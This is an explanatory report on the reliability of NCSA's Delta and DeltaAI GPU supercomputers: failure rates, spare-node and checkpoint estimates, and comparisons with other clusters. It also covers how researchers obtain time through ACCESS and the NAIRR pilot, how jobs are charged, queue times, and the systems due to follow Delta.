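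An availability of 99.3% matters much more to a job that needs every node at once than to someone using one node. The team simulated a month-long training job on all 608 H100s, with failed nodes taking 2.2 hours to return to service. The job needed 5% more GPUs, or about 31 spares, to keep running 99.9% of the time. Cutting the recovery time to five minutes reduced the requirement to 2%. DeltaAI has no GPUs beyond the 608, so a real job would have to leave some of them unused as spares. The team estimated that spares would cost over $1 million a month for a cluster of 1,000 nodes, which is much larger than DeltaAI.

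DeltaAI has an error somewhere every 1.9 hours and repairs take 2.2 hours, so just over one node is out of service on average. If failures occur at random, a simple calculation shows that covering all but 0.1% of the time takes six spare nodes, or 24 GPUs, which is close to the simulation's 31 spares. The number depends on the definition of a failure. If memory management errors are excluded, a failure occurs only every 42 hours, and two spare nodes are enough.

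Data from another cluster suggest that the lower failure rate, one every 42 hours, is more realistic for a training job than one every 1.9 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days of language-model training on 504 GPUs, or one every 78 hours.

The difference affects how often a long job should save a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. By a standard approximation, the best interval is the square root of twice the product of the save time and the mean time between failures. If saving takes five minutes, a job on all of DeltaAI should save every 34 minutes if failures come every 1.9 hours, or every 2.6 hours if failures come every 42 hours. Saving too often wastes computing time, and Cui and colleagues cite research that puts checkpointing overhead at up to 40%.

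### How far the results apply elsewhere

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Delta with two larger systems that use A100s: Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory, with 2,240 GPUs, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, with 7,604. Bode, Bauer and Bill Gropp were coauthors. The Delta data cover 849 GPUs over 388 days, from December 2022 to January 2024.

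| | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 7.32 million | 14.66 million | 45.79 million |
| Double-bit errors | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Separate double-bit events | 2 | 44 | 77 |
| GPU-hours per event | 3.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.59 million |

Delta was far more reliable than Polaris or Perlmutter. If each burst of double-bit errors counts as one event, Polaris's rate was about 11 times Delta's, and Perlmutter's was about six times Delta's. Events matter more to users than individual errors because a program stops at the first double-bit error, however many follow. Zhu and colleagues count every error in a burst and report that rates differed by more than three orders of magnitude. Polaris had 39,144 of its 39,837 double-bit errors on a single day.

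With only two events on Delta, these ratios are imprecise. At Perlmutter's rate, Delta would have had about 12 events, so chance probably does not explain Delta's lower count. But the Delta data include 400 A40s, which use a different type of memory, and the team could not tell them apart from the A100s. If the A40s contributed no errors, the expected number of events falls to between six and seven, and the evidence that Delta's A100s are unusually reliable becomes much weaker. The three centres also checked for errors at different intervals, from every four seconds on Polaris to every hour on Perlmutter.

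Delta's H100s look worse when compared with its A100s because those A100s had a low error rate. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the H100s had 17 double-bit errors and the A100s had one, although the A100s had more than four times as many GPU-hours. The H100s' error rate was therefore about 77 times that of Delta's A100s, but only about three times the rate of events on Polaris and five times the rate on Perlmutter. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different logs, but the result clearly depends heavily on which A100s are used for comparison.

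The data show that in its first months, DeltaAI had more uncorrectable memory errors per GPU than Delta, mainly because each GPU had more memory. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network failures, presents the 3.2-fold difference as a general fact about H100s and A100s, but the data don't support a claim that broad.

Meta's experience also suggests that DeltaAI's memory error rate may not be typical. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one every 295,000 GPU-hours. DeltaAI's H100s had an uncorrectable error every 89,000 GPU-hours. However, Meta counted only errors that interrupted a job. Between 5 and 15 jobs on DeltaAI failed after a memory error, or one every 140,000 to 430,000 GPU-hours. Meta's figure falls within that range, but DeltaAI's GPUs were idle for much of the time, so their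 failure rate while working was higher.

An average rate is also a poor guide to when errors will occur. Zhu and colleagues found no single-bit errors anywhere on Delta on 71% of days, but 112,656 on 14 August 2023, with about 300 a minute for eight hours. Only 43 GPUs had any, and most of those had them for one to three weeks, so focusing maintenance on GPUs with a bad history may achieve little. Zhu and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints more often while errors are frequent and less often otherwise. They found only weak links between errors and temperature, power use or utilisation, so there is little reason to adjust the comparison between A100s and H100s for how busy they were.

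Cui and Patke's group has since worked on predicting failures. Illinois ECE's *ECE Ph.D. student named Machine Learning Commons Rising Star* describes AI models that use DeltaAI's utilisation, temperature and error data to predict when errors will begin. The published failure data for both machines still end in March 2025, less than five months after DeltaAI became fully operational.

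## How researchers get time on the systems, 2022 to 2026

Most researchers get time on Delta and DeltaAI through ACCESS, the NSF programme that replaced XSEDE in 2022. AI projects can apply to the NAIRR pilot instead, and NCSA keeps a small share of both machines for researchers at Illinois. All three routes are free for ordinary research. Companies doing proprietary work pay by the hour, according to the University of Illinois' *Advanced Computing Resources (Delta and DeltaAI)*.

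### Applying to ACCESS

The ACCESS allocation policies require a project's leader to work in the US, be at least a graduate student, and belong to a US university, non-profit body, company or similar organisation. Undergraduates can join projects led by others. Any field of study qualifies, and the leader does not need a research grant. Researchers at companies must be prepared to publish their work openly.

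ACCESS tightened these rules in 2025 to follow new NSF guidance on research security. Under ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), project leaders and users need an institutional email address that matches their stated affiliation. Retired and self-employed researchers are no longer eligible. Collaborators abroad can still take part unless they have ties to countries or organisations on certain US government lists. One user with a mismatched address blocks all of a project's new requests.

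ACCESS's *Project Types* describes four tiers:

| Tier | Credit limit | Proposal | Review | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | short summary | eligibility and suitability | any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | 1 page | eligibility and suitability | any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | up to 3 pages | panel | any time |
| Maximize | none (awards time directly) | up to 10 pages | panel | every six months |

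Projects in the first three tiers receive credits, which they can use on any system in the programme. They get half at the start and can claim the rest after a progress report of up to three pages. ACCESS usually decides on these requests within two weeks, and most approvals take under 24 hours, according to workshop slides published by NJEdge (2026). Projects with a grant can run for as long as the grant does, while others get 12 months at a time, for up to five years.

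Maximize is much more demanding. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, applicants must submit measurements of how well their programs run at the planned scale and describe any other computers they can use. The panel can reject a proposal that lacks either. If a peer-reviewed grant already supports the work, the panel does not judge the science again and concentrates on the computing plan.

### From credits to GPU-hours

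To use Delta or DeltaAI, a project exchanges its credits for hours on that machine. One credit is worth roughly an hour on one CPU core, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and an hour on a GPU takes many more credits. Each machine has a fixed exchange rate, but NCSA can reduce or refuse an exchange if the work does not suit the machine or the machine is too busy.

Guidance from the university's Illinois Computes programme gives a good idea of the rates. Its *DeltaAI* page directs requests for less than 11,250 H100 hours, or roughly 22,500 A100 hours, to Explore or Discover. If that threshold corresponds to Discover's limit of 1.5 million credits, an hour costs about 133 credits on a DeltaAI superchip and about 67 on a Delta A100. An Explore project could then choose one of these:

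| | Credits | DeltaAI H100 hours | Delta A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| In total | 400,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The Delta figures are less certain because the guidance gives only a rough equivalence. DeltaAI is the better value for AI training because an H100 has about three times an A100's rated speed at half precision, while an hour on it is charged at about twice the rate. Delta's H200s are charged at three times the rate of its A100s, according to ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail*, so the same project could have about 2,000 hours on them.

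The first 1,500 GPU-hours on DeltaAI would run one node for about 16 days. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of text takes about 300 GPU-hours, on the assumptions used earlier, so a small project could do it five times before writing a progress report. Training such a model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 410,000 GPU-hours, which is 18 times what an Accelerate project could get, so it would need a Maximize award.

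### How NCSA charges for a job

NCSA charges for what a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it. On DeltaAI, one unit is one superchip reserved for one hour. A job that reserves a whole node for an hour is charged four units, even if three of the GPUs sit idle.

Asking for a lot of memory can also raise the price. Each superchip has 120 gigabytes of CPU memory, so a job that asks for one GPU and 200 gigabytes takes two superchips and pays for both. (NCSA's *Job Accounting* gives an example in which a job asks for 300 gigabytes and gets two superchips, but by NCSA's own figure it would need three.)

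A job will not start if the project's balance is too low to cover the time requested. NCSA considers refunds for jobs that fail for reasons outside the user's control. On Delta, NCSA measures GPU work in A100 hours and keeps a separate account for CPU time.

### The NAIRR pilot

The NAIRR pilot grew out of a 2020 law that set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI research. The task force suggested a pilot in January 2023, according to Bates's NSF article *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch one within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024. Its purpose was to help researchers and teachers who could not otherwise afford AI computing, and to test the idea before the government built a permanent version. NSF leads it with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 companies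 and non-profit groups.

NAIRR projects must involve AI, whereas ACCESS accepts projects in any subject. ACCESS researchers usually receive credits first and then choose a system. NAIRR applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess its fit with the pilot's priorities, its feasibility, the team's experience and the need for the computing. A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful projects to systems.

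According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the committee can assign a different system or a smaller amount than requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access, so ACCESS is much quicker for a small project. The pilot has since added start-up projects, which last up to three months on one system and get an answer within two weeks.

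NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects in the first round. NCSA reported that 27 of them received time on NSF-funded systems, and that a majority of those, or at least 14, were on Delta. The other eight went to Department of Energy systems. Delta's size probably explains much of its popularity. In January 2026, its 400 A100s in four-way nodes were still the largest group of that model among the pilot's federally supported systems.

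The best-documented NAIRR project on NCSA's machines is a study of compressed language models by doctoral students at the University of Utah, who used DeltaAI. Compression shrinks a model, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely, so it needs less memory and costs less to run. A compressed model can keep most of its accuracy and still become less dependable in other ways. The students set out to measure reliability, robustness and trustworthiness as well as accuracy. Bates and NCSA described the project in the pilot's first year, but neither reported findings.

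The other projects for which Bates names a system ran elsewhere. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train AI models of how antibodies and other proteins interact. A University of Michigan group used commercial services from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI to look for materials for storing energy. These examples show the pilot's range but little of what Delta and DeltaAI contributed to it.

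The pilot had made more than 150 awards by October 2024. It had served more than 400 research teams by autumn 2025, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, a notice on a research network's website. In September 2026 NSF reported a total of over 800 research projects. These announcements show that the pilot grew quickly, but not how hard it was to get in, because they don't include the number of requests or refusals.

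### How NCSA divides the machines

Illinois Computes has 20 of DeltaAI's 152 nodes (13%), and the other 132 are for NSF and NAIRR. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*, most of the machine is allocated through ACCESS, some through the NAIRR pilot, and some to Illinois researchers.

The 132 nodes contain 528 GPUs, but the pilot's slides from January 2026 list 456. The lower number matches the 114 nodes in ACCESS's description of DeltaAI. No public source explains the 18-node difference. The description may date from early 2025, when the machine seems to have had only 114 nodes. Or NSF's original award and 2024 supplement may have paid for 114 nodes, and money connected with NAIRR for the other 18. The first explanation is simpler, and another ACCESS page already lists all 152 nodes.

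For Delta, NCSA's *Types of Delta Allocations* gives percentages, in a version from July 2024:

| Share of Delta | Recipients |
|---|---|
| 90% | ACCESS projects |
| 5% | Illinois researchers |
| 2% | exploratory projects chosen by Delta's leaders |
| 1% | institutions in states with little federal research funding, and minority-serving institutions |
| 1% | data science projects |
| 1% | science gateways (websites that let a research community run programs on a supercomputer) |

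This list doesn't include a share for NAIRR, although NCSA's *Delta Allocations* says the pilot receives some of the GPU time. That time probably comes out of the 90%, because NAIRR projects also count as national use.

NCSA tells Illinois researchers to try ACCESS first and treats the local share of Delta as a fallback. Typical local awards go up to 25,000 GPU-hours. A 5% share of Delta's original 840 NVIDIA GPUs is about 370,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for about 15 awards of that size. DeltaAI's arrangement is more generous, since Illinois researchers who need more than 11,250 hours can apply directly to Illinois Computes.

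### Does supply meet demand?

Queue times are the best public evidence. The figures below, from ACCESS's *DeltaAI* and *Delta GPU* pages, cover the main production queues for the 30 days to 26 October 2026.

| GPUs | Jobs run | Average wait (hours) | Highest wait (hours) | Average run time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaAI H100 | 107,919 | 2.6 | 34.9 | 1.1 |
| Delta A100, four-way nodes | 79,251 | 5.1 | 29.9 | 1.5 |
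| Delta A40 | 60,307 | 4.2 | 125.6 | 2.5 |
| Delta H200 | 8,416 | 4.8 | 74.3 | 1.7 |

In every queue, the average job waited longer than it ran. The highest waits are probably averages for the worst day rather than waits for single jobs, because ACCESS lists run times on DeltaAI in the same way and gives a maximum of two hours, although jobs there can run for 48. If so, jobs in the A40 queue waited more than five days on average on the worst day of the month. Short test sessions on DeltaAI have their own queue, where the average wait is about six minutes, but they carry a higher hourly charge.

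Average waits of a few hours are not long for a free supercomputer and do not suggest a severe shortage. DeltaAI is clearly busier than in February 2025, when Bill Gropp could still see idle nodes. But queue times cover only people who already have an allocation, and don't show how many researchers received fewer hours than they requested, or none.

For Maximize awards, the largest ACCESS offers, a panel recommends an amount for each project without considering how much time is available. If the total far exceeds the time available, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. ACCESS does not state in its policies how often it has used this formula for Delta or DeltaAI. In its advice to applicants, ACCESS attributes most reduced or refused requests to poor justification, but it also warns of high demand and recommends choosing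 less busy systems.

In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the pilot's cloud services from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The pause left applicants more dependent on federally funded machines such as DeltaAI.

NCSA says that its work with NAIRR is "providing greater access to AI resources". The easy application for small projects and the pilot's reach both support this. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Computing capacity is a more serious limit, because DeltaAI can support many small projects but very little large-scale training. Its 528 NSF and NAIRR GPUs could supply at most 4.6 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 1,500 Explore projects, about 200 projects at the Accelerate limit, or 11 attempts to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

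### The position in December 2026

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF kept it going and is now making it permanent, though it has terminated many other grants since April 2025, including some for AI research. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center and funded with $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single application website, train users, coordinate the providers and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

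The money will not add any GPUs. NSF's call for proposals ruled out buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR will therefore still depend on machines that NSF, other agencies and companies pay for separately.

ACCESS will also open its next round of Maximize requests on 15 December 2026, for awards that start on 1 April 2027 and normally last a year. Delta may not be available for the full year, because ACCESS's record from December 2025 lists 31 August 2027 as the end of Delta's production service. Unless NSF extends that date, a project that wins time on Delta in April would have only five months to use it.

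NSF has not named a direct successor to Delta, but two other NSF-funded machines opened in autumn 2026. One of them, Nexus at Georgia Tech, received $20 million from NSF and opened in October. Georgia Tech developed it with the University of Illinois, and at least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers nationwide through ACCESS (Georgia Tech, 2026). It will also contribute to NAIRR.

Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is far larger, with 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, two generations newer than the A100 (Yarbrough 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). It reached 132 petaflop/s on the Linpack test, about seven times DeltaAI's score. Its advertised half-precision speed is 20 exaflop/s (20,000 petaflop/s), or 5 petaflop/s per GPU. That figure probably counts sparsity, as DeltaAI's advertised speed did. If so, Horizon is about 17 times as fast as DeltaAI by this measure.

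NCSA will also have a much larger machine of its own, Garnet, paid for with private money. In November 2026 NCSA (2026) announced a $334 million grant for the system from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The grant is more than 11 times what NSF has spent on DeltaAI. Garnet will have Blackwell GPUs, and NCSA expects to launch it in mid-2027 in the building that once held Blue Waters. It will be part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago.

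| System | GPUs | Status | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 448 A100, 400 A40, 64 H200, one AMD node | listed end August 2027 | mostly ACCESS; also NAIRR and Illinois |
| DeltaAI | 608 H100 | listed end November 2029 | mostly ACCESS; also NAIRR and Illinois |
| Nexus | not stated | opened October 2026 | at least 90% through ACCESS; also NAIRR |
| Horizon | 4,000 Blackwell | opened November 2026 | early users so far |
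| Garnet | not stated | due mid-2027 | researchers worldwide, with a share for Illinois |

Garnet could be running before Delta closes, but NCSA has not described it as a replacement or said that ACCESS will allocate any of its time. Groups that now use Delta through ACCESS can be more confident of getting time on DeltaAI and Nexus. Groups that move to DeltaAI or to Horizon's GPU nodes, both of which use NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processors, would need Arm versions of their software.
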